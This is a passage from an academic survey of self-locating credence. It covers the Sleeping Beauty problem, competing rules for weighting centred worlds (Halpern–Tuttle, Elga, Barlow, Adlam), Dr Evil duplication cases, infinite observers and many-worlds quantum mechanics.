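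In a synchronous system every live world has exactly one fitting centre, so the two rules always agree. They can also agree when the agent does not know the time. Suppose Bob does not notice the first toss and so cannot tell time 0 from time 1. His information set contains two points on each of the four runs, so the system is no longer synchronous, but both rules still give a probability of 2/3 to the first coin's landing heads. The rules can disagree only if the number of positions the agent might be in also differs from one live world to another.

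The lemma uses the number of centres that fit the agent's present evidence, and this number can change. In Conitzer's variant of Sleeping Beauty, the experimenters toss two fair coins on Sunday. However the coins land, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and she is shown the first coin on Monday and the second on Tuesday. She cannot tell the coins apart or remember the other waking. Before she looks, each of the four worlds has probability 1/4 and contains two centres that fit her evidence, so both rules give credence 1/2 to the coins having landed the same way.

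Then she sees heads. Both wakings fit what she sees if both coins landed heads, only one fits in each of the two worlds where the coins differ, and neither fits if both landed tails. The HT approach gives each of the three remaining worlds 1/3, so her credence that the coins match falls to 1/3. The Elga approach gives the world with two heads twice the weight of each of the other two, so this credence stays at 1/2. Conitzer uses the fall to 1/3 to argue against the HT approach.

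### Barlow's treatment of several observers

Barlow (2024), in *Inference for Multiple and Conditional Observers*, derives the two answers differently. Barlow wanted to settle whether Kolmogorov's axioms, the standard axioms of probability, can describe Sleeping Beauty. The axioms require that no event has a negative probability, that the whole space has probability 1, and that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up. A space that contains only heads and tails is too small, since no event in it has probability 1/3 if the coin is fair. Barlow therefore pairs each outcome of the experiment with a location, such as a day or a numbered room. These pairs are centred worlds, and Barlow treats uncertainty about the location in the same way as uncertainty about the outcome.

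The framework also covers several observers who exist at once. Barlow imagines identical AI programs in cells numbered on the outside. Chance decides how many cells contain a running program. The programs can all run on the same day, or a single program can run on successive days with no memory of earlier days, as in Beauty's case. The same mathematics applies to both versions, although Barlow leaves open whether they should have the same answer. Halpern's points mark only a time, so an information set cannot represent a program's uncertainty about which copy it is.

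An outside observer, who exists whatever happens, assigns the objective probabilities to the outcomes. To decide which probabilities an observer inside a cell might have, Barlow considers four principles:

- Null sets: an outcome with objective probability 0 also has probability 0 for the inside observer, who is certain to be at an occupied location.
- Indifference: given which locations are occupied, the inside observer is equally likely to be at any of them.
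- Equivalent information: an inside observer who learns "I am at location x" gives the outcomes the same probabilities as an outside observer who learns that location x is occupied.
- Principal Principle: the inside observer keeps the objective probabilities of the outcomes, conditional on there being at least one inside observer.

For Sleeping Beauty, let h be the probability of H1 and t the probability of T1. By the first principle she is certain to be at one of the three waking centres, so T2 has probability 1 − h − t. Indifference makes T1 and T2 equally likely, so h + 2t = 1. To apply equivalent information, we note that Beauty is always awake on Monday, so an outside observer who hears that she is awake then learns nothing about the coin. If Beauty learns that it is Monday, she should therefore also give heads 1/2, which requires h = t. The Principal Principle requires h = 1/2. No values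 of h and t satisfy all three equations, but any two of the equations have a solution:

| Principles, in addition to null sets | H1 | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference and equivalent information | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Indifference and the Principal Principle | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Equivalent information and the Principal Principle | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The first row is the Elga approach, and the second is the HT approach with an even split. In the third row, Beauty is certain when she wakes that it is Monday. All three rows satisfy Kolmogorov's axioms, so we cannot use the axioms to choose between 1/2 and 1/3.

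Barlow then proves that indifference and equivalent information lead to the Elga approach in general. Suppose that n particular locations, and no others, are occupied with objective probability q. Let T be the inside observer's probability for that outcome, and let x be one of the n locations. By indifference, the inside observer's probability for "these are the occupied locations, and I am at x" is T/n. By equivalent information, the same probability equals s × q/Q, where s is the inside observer's probability of being at x and Q is the objective probability that x is occupied. Therefore:

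T/(n × q) = s/Q

The right-hand side depends only on the location x, and the left-hand side depends only on which set of locations is occupied. The value must therefore be the same for every possible set that contains x, and for every location in such a set. If a chain of overlapping possible sets connects any two locations, the value is the same throughout. T is then proportional to q × n, the objective probability times the number of observers. Statisticians call this a size-biased distribution. We get one if we ask schoolchildren instead of teachers how big their class is, because a class of thirty then gives thirty answers rather than one.

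Halpern gets the same formula by requiring the probabilities of points on different runs to have the same ratio as the probabilities of the runs. Barlow's two principles, indifference and equivalent information, are weaker. Suppose Beauty wakes only once, in room 1 after heads and in room 2 after tails, and the rooms look alike. No outcome puts her in both rooms, so nothing connects the two locations, and Barlow's principles are compatible with any credence in heads. Halpern's requirement makes it 1/2, as does the HT approach. Barlow acknowledges that the principles do not fix the probabilities when the locations are unconnected, but thinks such cases do not matter much in applications.

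Barlow's counterpart of Lemma 3.1 is that all four principles can hold together only if every outcome with observers has the same number of them. In that case, the measures in the first two rows of the table, which Barlow calls the thirder measure and the halfer measure, are equal.

### Evidence that arrives later

The halfer measure agrees with the HT approach when Beauty first wakes, but the two can differ once she learns more. Barlow updates the halfer measure by ordinary conditioning on the space of centres. Let N(w) be the number of centres in w at the start, and n(w) the number still consistent with what she has learned. Each centre in w began with a probability proportional to P(w)/N(w), so her credence in w is now proportional to P(w) × n(w)/N(w). The HT approach instead gives a weight of P(w) to every world with at least one consistent centre, whatever the share n(w)/N(w).

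The case of the volunteer who wakes once, twice or four times shows how much the rules can differ. Each cell gives her credences in one, two and four wakings, in that order.

| What she learns | HT approach | Halfer measure | Elga approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| only that she is awake | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 |
| this is her first waking | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 8/11, 2/11, 1/11 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
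| this is not her first waking | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 2/5, 3/5 | 0, 1/4, 3/4 |

On the Elga approach, she can get the second and third rows either by conditioning the credences in the first row or by applying the rule afresh to the centres that remain. Barlow proves that the two methods agree in general and calls this the restriction property. They agree because the weight of a centre is the probability of its world, which does not depend on how many other centres the world contains. The halfer measure lacks this property, because a centre that began with a quarter of its world's probability would have all of it if we started again with that centre alone. Someone who uses the HT approach starts again with each new information set, so she does not condition her earlier credences about which centre she is at.

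Halpern describes the same difference with a larger model, in which the experimenters tell Beauty with probability α on Monday what day it is. This adds a heads run and a tails run in which they tell her. If she hears that it is Monday, her information set contains one point from each of the two new runs, and the HT approach gives heads 1/2. If she hears nothing and splits the probability of each run evenly, her credence in heads conditional on its being Monday is 2/3. So her credence on learning that it is Monday differs from her earlier credence conditional on its being Monday.

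Halpern also says that Beauty's unconditional credence in heads is 1/2 when she wakes and hears nothing. In this model that is exactly right only if α is 0. On the new tails run she forgets the announcement, so her Tuesday waking is like any other on which she hears nothing, and that run also passes through the information set. The HT formula then gives her a credence in heads of (1 − α)/(2 − α), which is about 0.47 if α is 0.1. This does not affect the figure of 2/3 or Halpern's contrast.

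Starting with the centres, as Schwarz prefers, requires no such conversion. In *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) give each centre a probability before any evidence. A person's credences are these prior probabilities conditional on her present total evidence. If wakings are the only centres, both of Barlow's measures fit this scheme. The thirder measure gives each centre a prior weight of P(w), and the halfer measure gives it P(w)/N(w). The HT approach does not fit, because it gives heads 1/2 both before and after Beauty learns that it is Monday. A single prior can give both values only if it gives Tuesday a probability of 0, as in the third row of Barlow's solutions.

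If each centre starts with the weight of its world, the tails world in Beauty's case is twice as probable as the heads world before any evidence, although the coin is fair. Dogramaci and colleagues find it strange that the outcomes of a fair toss should have unequal priors, but they show that this follows from assumptions that each look plausible. One such assumption is that, supposing it is Monday, a fair coin not yet tossed is as likely to land heads as tails.

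## What counts as a centre, and how to divide a world's probability

The Elga approach multiplies a world's probability by its number of fitting centres, so we can't apply it until we decide how to count centres. The HT approach doesn't need that number to give the probabilities of worlds. But someone who also wants to know how likely it is that today is Monday must divide each world's probability among its centres.

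### What to mark

Quine used a point in space and time as the centre, Lewis used an inhabitant of the world, and Halpern used only a time. Many philosophers now use an individual and a time, so that a centred world is a triple (w, t, i) of a world, a time and an individual.

A time alone is enough to mark the centre for Sleeping Beauty, who knows who she is, but not when two people have the same experiences at the same moment. Suppose researchers toss a fair coin while a volunteer is asleep, and make an exact duplicate of her if it lands tails. Everyone wakes at eight the next morning, in identical rooms and with the same memories. Each of the two runs has one point at eight o'clock, so if points are the centres, both rules give heads a credence of 1/2. But two people wake on the tails run, and either could be the original. If we count each of them as a centre, the Elga approach gives heads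 1/3. To count both, we have to mark the agent as well, so an information set contains positions (r, m, i) for a run, a time and an agent.

Quine's points would separate the two women, because they wake in different rooms, but the points fail if two minds can be in the same place at the same time. Lewis worried about two cats in one spot. Liao adds a conscious ghost to Perry's supermarket, exactly where Perry is when he realises that he is making a mess. The ghost is not making a mess, so Perry's belief should be true of Perry and false of the ghost, but a centre consisting only of a place and a time cannot distinguish them.

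The triple can distinguish them, since they are different individuals, but Liao also has a counterexample to it. Suppose an older Perry has travelled back in time and is standing elsewhere in the shop at the same moment. Young Perry is making a mess, but old Perry is not. The two Perrys are one person at one time in one world, so they share the same triple, and "I am making a mess" would have to be true of both or neither.

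Liao considers several repairs. Replacing the person with their temporal part does not help, because Perry's temporal part at that moment includes everything that is then part of him, both the young man and the old one. Using personal time, which tracks changes such as new memories and lost hair, fails for a person who exists forever with one unchanging pain, because no change distinguishes one moment from another. Adding a place to the triple distinguishes the two Perrys, but it does not distinguish a ghost from its earlier self if the ghost travels back to the spot where it already is. In general, if a centre is a short list of features, we can describe two individuals who share every feature on the list but differ in some other way.

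That leaves two options. A centre could be a complete list of an individual's features, but this is circular for anyone who agrees with Lewis that a property is a set of possible individuals. Or a centre could simply be a possible individual, with no further account of what makes it that individual. Persons and times are then convenient labels that usually pick out the right individual. Liao prefers this second option and argues that Lewis held it all along, although philosophers usually credit him with the triple. Lewis attributes beliefs to momentary stages of a person, as in the case of the insomniac, and young Perry and old Perry are two stages at one time. Lewis also never tried to define what makes something a single stage, but this is weaker evidence because it is only an omission.

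Assigning credences requires only that any two positions a person might occupy have different labels. The triple provides these except in stories about time travel.

### Wakings or minutes

Even with the right labels, we have to decide how to count. In this illustration, the coin is fair, and Beauty wakes once for 120 minutes after heads, or twice for 60 minutes each after tails. She cannot tell how long she has been awake.

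| What we count | Heads | Tails | Credence in heads, Elga approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wakings | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Minutes awake | 120 | 120 | 1/2 |

The HT approach gives heads 1/2 whether we count wakings or minutes as centres, but this choice can still affect how a world's probability is divided among its centres. If the Monday waking after tails lasted 90 minutes and the Tuesday waking 30, Monday would get half of the tails world's probability if we counted wakings and three-quarters if we counted minutes.

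The two counts agree again if Beauty can sense how long she has been awake. In her thirtieth minute, one minute of the heads world and two minutes of the tails world fit her evidence, so the Elga approach gives heads 1/3. If she is still awake after an hour, she is certain of heads.

The usual story avoids the issue because its wakings are all alike. Since the triple contains a time, we might count moments, but Dogramaci and colleagues point out that a person plausibly has infinitely many time-slices. They assume a finite number and admit that this is an extreme idealisation. Without that assumption we need a measure, such as clock duration or the number of thoughts, and different measures can give different answers. If a drug halved the speed of Beauty's thinking after heads, her long waking would contain as many thoughts as one short one, and counting thoughts would again give 1/3.

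### Leaving the shares open

Halpern and Tuttle's rule gives no probability to either tails centre alone, so the probability that it is Monday could be anything from 1/2 to 1. The rule is enough for questions about the coin, but it would not have helped Lingens choose between going up and going down. The Elga approach cannot leave these probabilities open, because it gives every fitting centre in a world the same weight.

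### Dr Evil and equal shares

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga argues that two centres in the same world deserve equal credence if the people at them are in subjectively indistinguishable states. In his example, Dr Evil is in a battlestation on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when the Philosophy Defense Force sends him a message. It tells him that it has made a duplicate of him, who lives in a replica of the battlestation and always has experiences just like his. It will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders within ten minutes. Dr Evil knows that the Force never sends false messages. Elga concludes that Dr Evil should be 50% confident that he is the duplicate, and that he should surrender.

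Dr Evil can't tell from his memories of growing up as an evil mastermind whether he is Dr Evil or the duplicate, because he knows that the duplicate has the same memories and is misled by them about who he is. The principle applies only to centres in the same world, so it doesn't imply that we should be as confident of being a brain in a vat, in some other possible world, as of being an ordinary person. Elga calls that stronger claim absurd.

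His argument uses a simpler case, in which researchers duplicate a man called Al overnight and both men wake in indistinguishable states. Elga adds a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads and no effect on the duplication. There are now four centres, and he makes three claims about Al's credences on waking:

1. Al's credence in heads is 0.1.
2. His credence in heads, given that he is Al, is 0.1.
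3. His credence in heads is also 0.1 given that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

By the second claim, "tails, and I am Al" is nine times as probable as "heads, and I am Al". By the third, so is "tails, and I am the duplicate". The two tails centres are therefore equally probable. Tails has 0.9 in total, so each tails centre gets 0.45, and each heads centre gets 0.05. Al's credence that he is Al is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5. Since the coin had nothing to do with the duplication, Elga concludes that this credence should be 0.5 without the coin too.

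The third claim is the controversial one, and Elga defends it with a variant in which only one man wakes. If the coin lands heads, Al wakes and the duplicate stays in a coma; if it lands tails, the reverse happens. Whoever wakes knows exactly what the third claim supposes. The night before, Al's credence in heads was 0.1, and Elga says the man who wakes has neither gained nor lost any information relevant to the coin.

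### Is the argument circular?

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, object that the coma step is justifiable only if one assumes indifference from the start. A short calculation shows how close the third claim is to the conclusion. Let p be Al's credence that he is Al, however the coin landed. Then "heads, and I am Al" has probability 0.1p, and "tails, and I am the duplicate" has probability 0.9(1 − p). The credence in the third claim is therefore

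0.1p / (0.1p + 0.9(1 − p)),

which equals 0.1 only if p = 1/2. If p were 0.7, it would be 0.07 / 0.34, or about 0.21. Given the first two claims, the third is thus equivalent to equal shares. The argument could still succeed if the coma case supported the third claim independently. That requires two steps: the man who wakes must have a credence of 0.1 in heads, and this must equal Al's conditional credence in the original case.

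Weatherson, in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, rejects the first step. He distinguishes risk, as in roulette, where we have good reason to assign a particular probability, from uncertainty, where we do not. Evidence can turn risk into uncertainty. Suppose Mack rolls a fair die and bets on the horse with that number in a six-horse race. Jane knows this but knows nothing about the horses. When she hears that Mack has won, she learns that the die landed 2 if and only if horse 2 won, so her precise opinion about the die may become as vague as her opinion about the horse. The man who wakes in the coma case likewise learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al.

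Weatherson represents such a vague opinion with a set of probability functions. Al's credence that he is Al might cover every value from 0.2 to 0.8, and so might his credence that he is the duplicate. This treats the two possibilities alike without giving each a credence of 1/2.

Vague credences may not settle what a person should do. Suppose surrendering is worth 0 to Dr Evil, and refusing is worth 50 if he is the original and −100 if he is the duplicate. With equal credences, refusing is worth −25, so he should surrender. If his credence that he is the duplicate ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, refusing is worth anything from 20 to −70. Weatherson accepts that ignorance of one's identity gives little guidance. Elga's view has the awkward consequence that Dr Evil could have protected himself by building hundreds of brains in vats with experiences like his and arranging to torture any that surrendered.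 The Force could then respond by building thousands more brains.

Someone who uses the HT approach can accept the first step and reject the second. In the coma case, each world contains one centre that fits the evidence, so heads keeps its probability of 0.1. But on this approach a person does not get new credences by conditioning earlier credences about which centre is theirs. Al could have p = 0.7, and so a conditional credence of 0.21 in heads, and still give heads 0.1 after learning that the condition was true. Elga considers a delayed version, in which both men wake and one falls into a coma five minutes later. He argues that shortening the delay to nothing should make no difference. An HT reasoner agrees, since he gives heads 0.1 with or without the delay, and denies only that this credence has to match his earlier conditional credence.

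### Which centres are alike?

Weatherson also shows that Elga's principle needs more careful wording. In his example, Dr Evil makes 999 duplicates of a woman called Dakota and puts the thousand women in cells whose colours change gradually from green through blue, red and yellow and back to green. Neighbouring cells look the same. If Dakota must give equal credence to being in any two neighbouring cells, she must give equal credence to all thousand, even though she can see that her walls are green. Weatherson suggests counting two positions as similar only if they are indistinguishable from exactly the same positions.

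In another case, Leslie knows that she will wake twice in the night, but not the exact half-life of a new element. Each of the uncountably many possible half-lives has probability 0 for her, and so does each complete centred world. So she satisfies Elga's principle trivially, even if she is certain, for no reason, that this is her second waking. To rule this out, the principle has to cover broader hypotheses such as "this is my first waking".

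Dogramaci and colleagues distinguish Elga's principle, which applies to centres with the same evidence, from a stronger one that gives all the centres in a world equal probability before any evidence. Their main concern is scepticism. Some cosmological theories imply that the universe contains a vast number of Boltzmann brains, which form by chance, last a moment and have random experiences. If most beings with my evidence are Boltzmann brains, and the centres have equal probability, I must either doubt the cosmology or believe that I am probably hallucinating.

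They therefore examine a biased rule, on which a deceived centre gets only a fraction of the probability of an undeceived one in the same world. If that fraction is a tenth, then in a world with one ordinary observer and nine deceived duplicates, the ordinary observer's share rises from 0.1 to 1/1.9, or about 0.53. With a million duplicates, the share is still only about 1 in 100,000, so the bias has to be severe to avoid scepticism.

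How we share probability within worlds can also affect the probabilities of the worlds themselves. In their example, one undeceived person exists on Monday, and a fair coin then settles whether a deceived person (heads) or an undeceived one (tails) exists on Tuesday. Suppose the Monday centres of the two worlds have equal weight, since the coin is fair and nobody has tossed it yet. If each undeceived person's centre has a weight of 1 and the deceived person's has 0.1, the heads world has a total weight of 1.1 and the tails world 2, so the prior probability of heads is 1.1/3.1, or about 0.35.

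### Adlam's case that nothing fixes the shares

Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, argues that any division of a world's probability among its centres is rational, as long as the numbers are consistent probabilities. The argument does not apply to everyday uncertainty about the time. Someone who wakes without an alarm may not know whether it is seven or eight, but in each possible world she wakes at one particular time that morning. The positions she considers possible therefore belong to different worlds, and she can base her credences on what she knows about how long she sleeps. Adlam calls this superficially self-locating uncertainty. Uncertainty is purely self-locating when all the positions belong to one world, as they do for Dr Evil once he knows everything else. His credences have no physical process to reflect, because none placed him in one body rather than the other.

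A small change can turn uncertainty about the world into uncertainty about one's place in it. Suppose two copies of a woman wake, one with hair dyed blue and the other green. If one dye makes the eyes sting and neither copy knows which, then "the copy with sore eyes has blue hair" is an ordinary hypothesis about dyes. If the copies feel the same and each knows all the physical facts about both, each can be uncertain only about which copy she is.

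Adlam uses this distinction against equal shares. With ordinary uncertainty, indifference gives different answers depending on how we divide the possibilities. For example, we could divide the results of a die into six faces or into "1" and "not 1". The way the die lands makes the six faces the right division if it is fair, but not if it is loaded. In a purely self-locating case, nothing corresponds to the throw. Adlam sees no fact that makes giving each conscious observer one share better than sharing by body mass, though we may find it more natural.

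A second argument concerns the purpose of the credences. Experimenters assign the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 to five comatose copies of a woman and feed each copy in proportion to her number. On waking, each must bet on what her number is before she can find out how heavy she is. None of them can tell which copy she is, so they all bet the same way. They should bet on 1 if they want the largest total winnings, because two of them will win, but on 10 if they care about each copy in proportion to her mass. Adlam concludes that the credences they act on merely express how much they care about each copy.

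The distinction also gives Adlam a reason to reject the second step of Elga's argument. The man in the coma case has only superficial uncertainty because his two positions lie in different worlds, so the chance of heads can fix his credence. In the original case, Al's conditional credence depends on how he divides each world's probability between himself and the duplicate, and Adlam holds that nothing fixes this division. Adlam suggests that Sleeping Beauty should give heads a credence of 1/2 both before and after she learns that it is Monday, as on the HT approach.

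One objection to this freedom is that Dr Evil and his duplicate could each be certain that he is the original without either being irrational. Adlam considers a related worry. If none of the observers I might be is a simulation, I should be certain that I am not one. If just one in a thousand is, it seems that I should be nearly certain. Adlam replies that the certainty in the first case may concern an uncentred claim, that experiences like mine are incompatible with being a simulation, and that this claim is false in the second case. Adlam's reply explains why certainty about the uncentred claim disappears. But in the first case I was also certain of "I am not a simulation", and on Adlam's view a single simulation among a thousand observers, or a million, makes every credence in that statement permissible. Adlam has a good case that no physical process determines the shares. It is less clear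 that similar evidence places no constraint on them, and Weatherson's sets of probabilities preserve some symmetry without requiring equal numbers.

### Infinitely many centres

Some cosmological theories describe a universe with infinitely many observers. If a world contains an endless list of centres that fit the evidence, they cannot have equal shares of its probability under the usual rules. Countable additivity requires the probability of the whole list to equal the sum of the probabilities of its members. That sum is infinite if every centre has the same positive share and 0 if every centre has 0, but the world's probability is positive and finite.

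Dorr and Arntzenius (2016), in *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, require only that probabilities add up for finitely many exclusive possibilities, rather than countable additivity. Each centre can therefore have probability 0 while all of them together have probability 1.

A story of Weatherson's shows a problem with equal shares. Dr Evil has made infinitely many immortal duplicates of Morgan and wipes their memories every fifty years, for ever. On her left leg is her number among the duplicates, and on her right the number of times he has wiped her memory, both in ink she can't see. If the left number is 57, only 58 possible right numbers, from 0 to 57, are no larger, and infinitely many are larger. With equal shares, the probability that the left number is at least as large as the right is therefore 0, and the same holds for any other left number. But if the right number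 is 68, only 68 possible left numbers are smaller, so the probability that the left is at least as large is 1, and the same holds for any other right number. Morgan knows in advance that she will be certain of one answer if she learns the left number and of the opposite answer if she learns the right. Weatherson takes this as strong evidence against equal shares.

Unequal shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on would add up to 1, but we would need a reason to put the centres in one order rather than another. Claims about what most observers see also depend on the order. In the universe that the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann described, observations like ours occur infinitely often, and so do those of Boltzmann brains. If we alternate ordinary observations with those of Boltzmann brains, the proportion of ordinary ones approaches 1/2. If we list two from Boltzmann brains after each ordinary one, it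 approaches 1/3. Dorr and Arntzenius note that one could take the limit over longer and longer stretches of time, but ask what would make that the right comparison and how to extend it to universes that are also infinite in space. Pruss claims that in such a universe we can give no informative probability to observing anything in particular, even in daily life, and at most an interval from 0 to 1.

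Trouble can arise even if every world with positive probability is finite. Weatherson imagines that Dr Evil rolls a fair die and tortures Odysseus if it lands 6. Otherwise he releases Odysseus, makes two duplicates of him, tells them the same story and rolls again. He doubles the group each time the die does not land 6, so the total number of people is 1, 3, 7 and so on. Under the Elga approach, we multiply the probability of each total by the number of people, which gives about 0.17, 0.42, 0.81 and so on, increasing each time. These figures have an infinite sum, so we cannot rescale them to sum to 1. Under the HT approach with equal shares, Odysseus's credence that he will be tortured is about 0.62, since Dr Evil tortures more than half of the people in each of these worlds. Yet Odysseus knows that Dr Evil is about to roll a fair die and will torture him only if it lands 6.

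### Many-worlds quantum mechanics

Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Hugh Everett put forward in 1957, ordinary experiments raise the question of how to divide a world's probability. The interpretation's "worlds" are branches of one physical reality, so Adlam counts all of them together as a single possible world. Quantum mechanics represents a system by a state, which can be a sum of components, each multiplied by a number called its amplitude. On Everett's view, no component ever disappears. If an observer looks at a cat whose state combines "alive" and "dead", the resulting state has two branches, one in which an observer sees a live cat and one in which an observer sees a dead cat. In *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, Wallace (2026) argues that current physics, taken at face value, commits us to such branches.

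A branch's weight is the square of the size of its amplitude. Suppose the live branch has weight 0.9 and the dead branch 0.1. Standard quantum mechanics uses these weights as the probabilities of the two results, and experiments confirm such predictions. Ridley (2025), in *Many Retrocausal Worlds*, describes two difficulties for Everett's view. The first is that both results are certain to occur, so there seems to be nothing to be uncertain about. The second is that, even if there is something to be uncertain about, we still need to know why the probabilities should equal the weights.

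Centred credences offer an answer to the first difficulty. After the branches have formed, but before she looks, an observer could know the complete physical state and still not know which branch she is in, much as Lewis's gods did not know which mountain was theirs. According to Wallace, almost all our beliefs in a branching universe, apart from those about fundamental physics, would be self-locating. The choice of centre matters here too. Philosophers disagree about whether one world splits into several or separate histories share their early stages. On the second view, an observer could wonder which history she belongs to even before the experiment. Ridley places the centres in worlds that extend through time, and argues that this removes the first difficulty.

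The second difficulty is that equal shares conflict with the physics. Before they look, the two observers are in indistinguishable states, so Elga's principle seems to give each branch 1/2 instead of 0.9 and 0.1. Wallace denies that there is any definite number of branches. A description with 100 branches can be replaced by a finer one with 10,000, and we have no reason to expect the ratio of live to dead branches to stay even roughly the same. Weights do not have this problem, because when a branch divides, its parts have the same total weight as the original. If there is no definite number of branches, Elga's principle does not apply to them, but that alone does not show that credences should follow the weights.

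Some physicists and philosophers try to supply the missing reason from symmetry. On one proposal, an observer's credence about her branch should not depend on changes that affect only her surroundings. Suppose that branch A has weight 2/3 and branch B has weight 1/3. If a distant event divides A into two branches, each of weight 1/3, there are three branches of equal weight, and treating them alike gives A a total credence of 2/3. Since the event affects only her surroundings, her credence in A should also be 2/3 without it.

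Adlam replies that such symmetries belong to the process that creates all the observers, and that no further process puts one of them in a particular branch. A symmetry in how a coin falls is relevant to a bet because the fall determines the result, but nothing determines which observer I am. Adlam also observes that anyone who lets weights override the number of observers has given up the idea that reason always requires an equal share of credence for each observer. Ridley also rejects the existing derivations and tries to base the probabilities on a version of quantum mechanics that treats past and future alike. Ridley then spreads credence over the regions of the quantum state where a pattern with the mathematical form of the usual probability rule occurs.

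*The Quantum Doomsday Argument* asks why indifference seems right for ordinary duplicates but wrong for observers in different branches. Its answer draws on a view of possibility that is guided by physics and suggests a quantum version of Lewis's realism about possible worlds. If each branch is a separate possible world, an observer who wonders which branch she is in has ordinary uncertainty about which world is actual. Elga's principle covers only centres in the same world, so it would not apply to her.

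## Arguments for each way of weighting worlds

When worlds differ in how many centres fit the evidence, arithmetic alone does not determine whether to use the HT approach or the Elga approach. Philosophers have debated this mainly through the Sleeping Beauty problem. In 1997, the game theorists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published a version of the puzzle and gave a reason for each answer without endorsing either. Elga argued for 1/3 in 2000, and David Lewis replied in 2001 that the answer is 1/2. According to *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans 2026), most positions published since then agree with Elga's.

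### Elga's two steps

Elga compares Beauty's three waking centres in pairs, starting with T1 and T2. Suppose someone tells her when she wakes that the coin landed tails. She then knows which world is actual, and her experience does not favour either day, so she should be 50% confident that it is Monday. Elga assumes that the credence she should have after learning something is the credence she should already have conditional on it. So T1 and T2 should be equally probable even before anyone tells her the result.

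To compare H1 with T1, Elga changes the time of the toss. The researchers have to wake Beauty on Monday in any case, so they could toss the coin on Monday evening, and Elga says this should make no difference to her credence on waking. If somebody then tells her it is Monday, her credence in heads is her credence that a fair coin not yet tossed will land heads, which should be 1/2. So by the same assumption, H1 and T1 should already be equally probable. All three centres therefore have the same probability, and heads gets 1/3.

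The second step makes H1 and T1 equally probable. Halpern credits Alan Hájek with observing that heads can then have a probability of 1/2 only if T2 has a probability of 0. Anyone who accepts the second step and is not certain on waking that it is Monday must therefore give heads less than 1/2, and the first step determines only how much less. Patrick Hawley keeps the probability of heads at 1/2 by holding that Beauty should be certain that it is Monday, but few have followed him.

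### Lewis's reply

Lewis accepted that T1 and T2 are equally probable, and he accepted the assumption about conditional credences. But he started from the premise that only new relevant evidence should change a credence. On Sunday, Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 and she is certain that she will wake. When she wakes, she learns something centred: that she is at H1, T1 or T2. Lewis held that this is not evidence about how the coin landed. Her credence in heads therefore stays at 1/2, and T1 and T2 get 1/4 each.

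The difficulty arises when somebody tells her that it is Monday. She rules out T2 and rescales the rest, so her credence in heads becomes 0.5 / 0.75 = 2/3. If the researchers toss the coin on Monday evening, she is 2/3 confident before the toss that a fair coin will land heads. Halpern shows that Bayes' rule requires this of someone who gives heads 1/2 on waking. Given heads, she can only be awake on Monday, but given tails, there is an even chance that it is Tuesday, so "it is Monday" supports heads. Halpern adds that this calculation assumes the figure of 1/2 and so cannot be used to defend it.

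| Credence in heads | On Sunday | On waking | On learning that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elga | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewis | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| HT approach | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The third row shows the view of the "double halfers", who keep their credence at 1/2 throughout. They avoid both odd changes in the other rows, but they have to give up the assumption about conditional credences that Elga and Lewis share.

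Lewis's 1979 paper does not support his answer of 2001. Elga took his framework from the earlier paper, where the objects of credence are sets of centred worlds, and Lewis used the same three centres in his reply, disagreeing only about their probabilities. The 1979 formulas add up these probabilities once we have them, and they work as well with 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3 as with 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. In 1979 Lewis thought that moving to centred worlds would change very little in decision theory, but Elga replied that it raises at least one new question, about how to revise beliefs over time.

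### Does Beauty learn anything by waking?

Elga agreed with Lewis that Beauty gets no new information, in the sense that waking rules out no possible world. He thought her credence should change because the time has become relevant to how the coin landed. On Sunday she might not know whether it is 1:01 or 1:02, but she gives heads 1/2 either way. When she wakes, she gives heads 1/2 if it is Monday and 0 if it is Tuesday. Her overall credence is a weighted average of the two, and with a weight of 2/3 on Monday it comes to 1/3. But Lewis's answer is also a weighted average. He gives Monday a weight of 3/4 and heads a credence of 2/3 if it is Monday, which comes to 1/2 (3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 0). Elga's explanation therefore shows how a credence could change without new information, but not that Beauty's should.

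Other defenders of 1/3 say that Beauty does learn something. Winkler, in *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy*, imagines a display in Beauty's room that counts the days since the Chicxulub asteroid impact. When she wakes, it reads 24,120,373,498. She can't tell which day of the week that is, but she now knows that she is awake on that day, and she did not know beforehand that she would be. If that day is as likely to be the Monday as the Tuesday, she had an even chance of being awake on it after heads and was certain to be awake on it after tails. By Bayes' rule, her credence in heads should fall to 1/3. Winkler suggests that she would learn much the same thing without the display, because moments exist whether or not they are labelled.

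Michael Titelbaum makes a similar argument with coloured paper in his Technicolor Beauty case. A friend of Beauty's rolls a die on Sunday. If the result is odd, he will show her red paper on Monday and blue on Tuesday. If it is even, he will reverse the order. He cannot show her any paper on a day when she sleeps.

| World | Probability | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, odd | 1/4 | red | asleep |
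| Heads, even | 1/4 | blue | asleep |
| Tails, odd | 1/4 | red | blue |
| Tails, even | 1/4 | blue | red |

If Beauty sees red, she can rule out the second world. The other three were equally probable, so her credence in heads should be 1/3. If she sees blue, she can rule out the first world and gets the same result. Since she will arrive at 1/3 whichever colour she sees, it seems her credence should be 1/3 before she looks.

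Jiaxuan Zhang defends a probability of 1/2 for heads in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (March 2026). Zhang grants that the probability is 1/3 given that Beauty sees red, and also given that she sees blue, but objects that these cases overlap, because after tails she sees both colours. Each case has a probability of 3/4. Because of the overlap, it does not follow that heads has a probability of 1/3 overall, and Zhang recovers 1/2.

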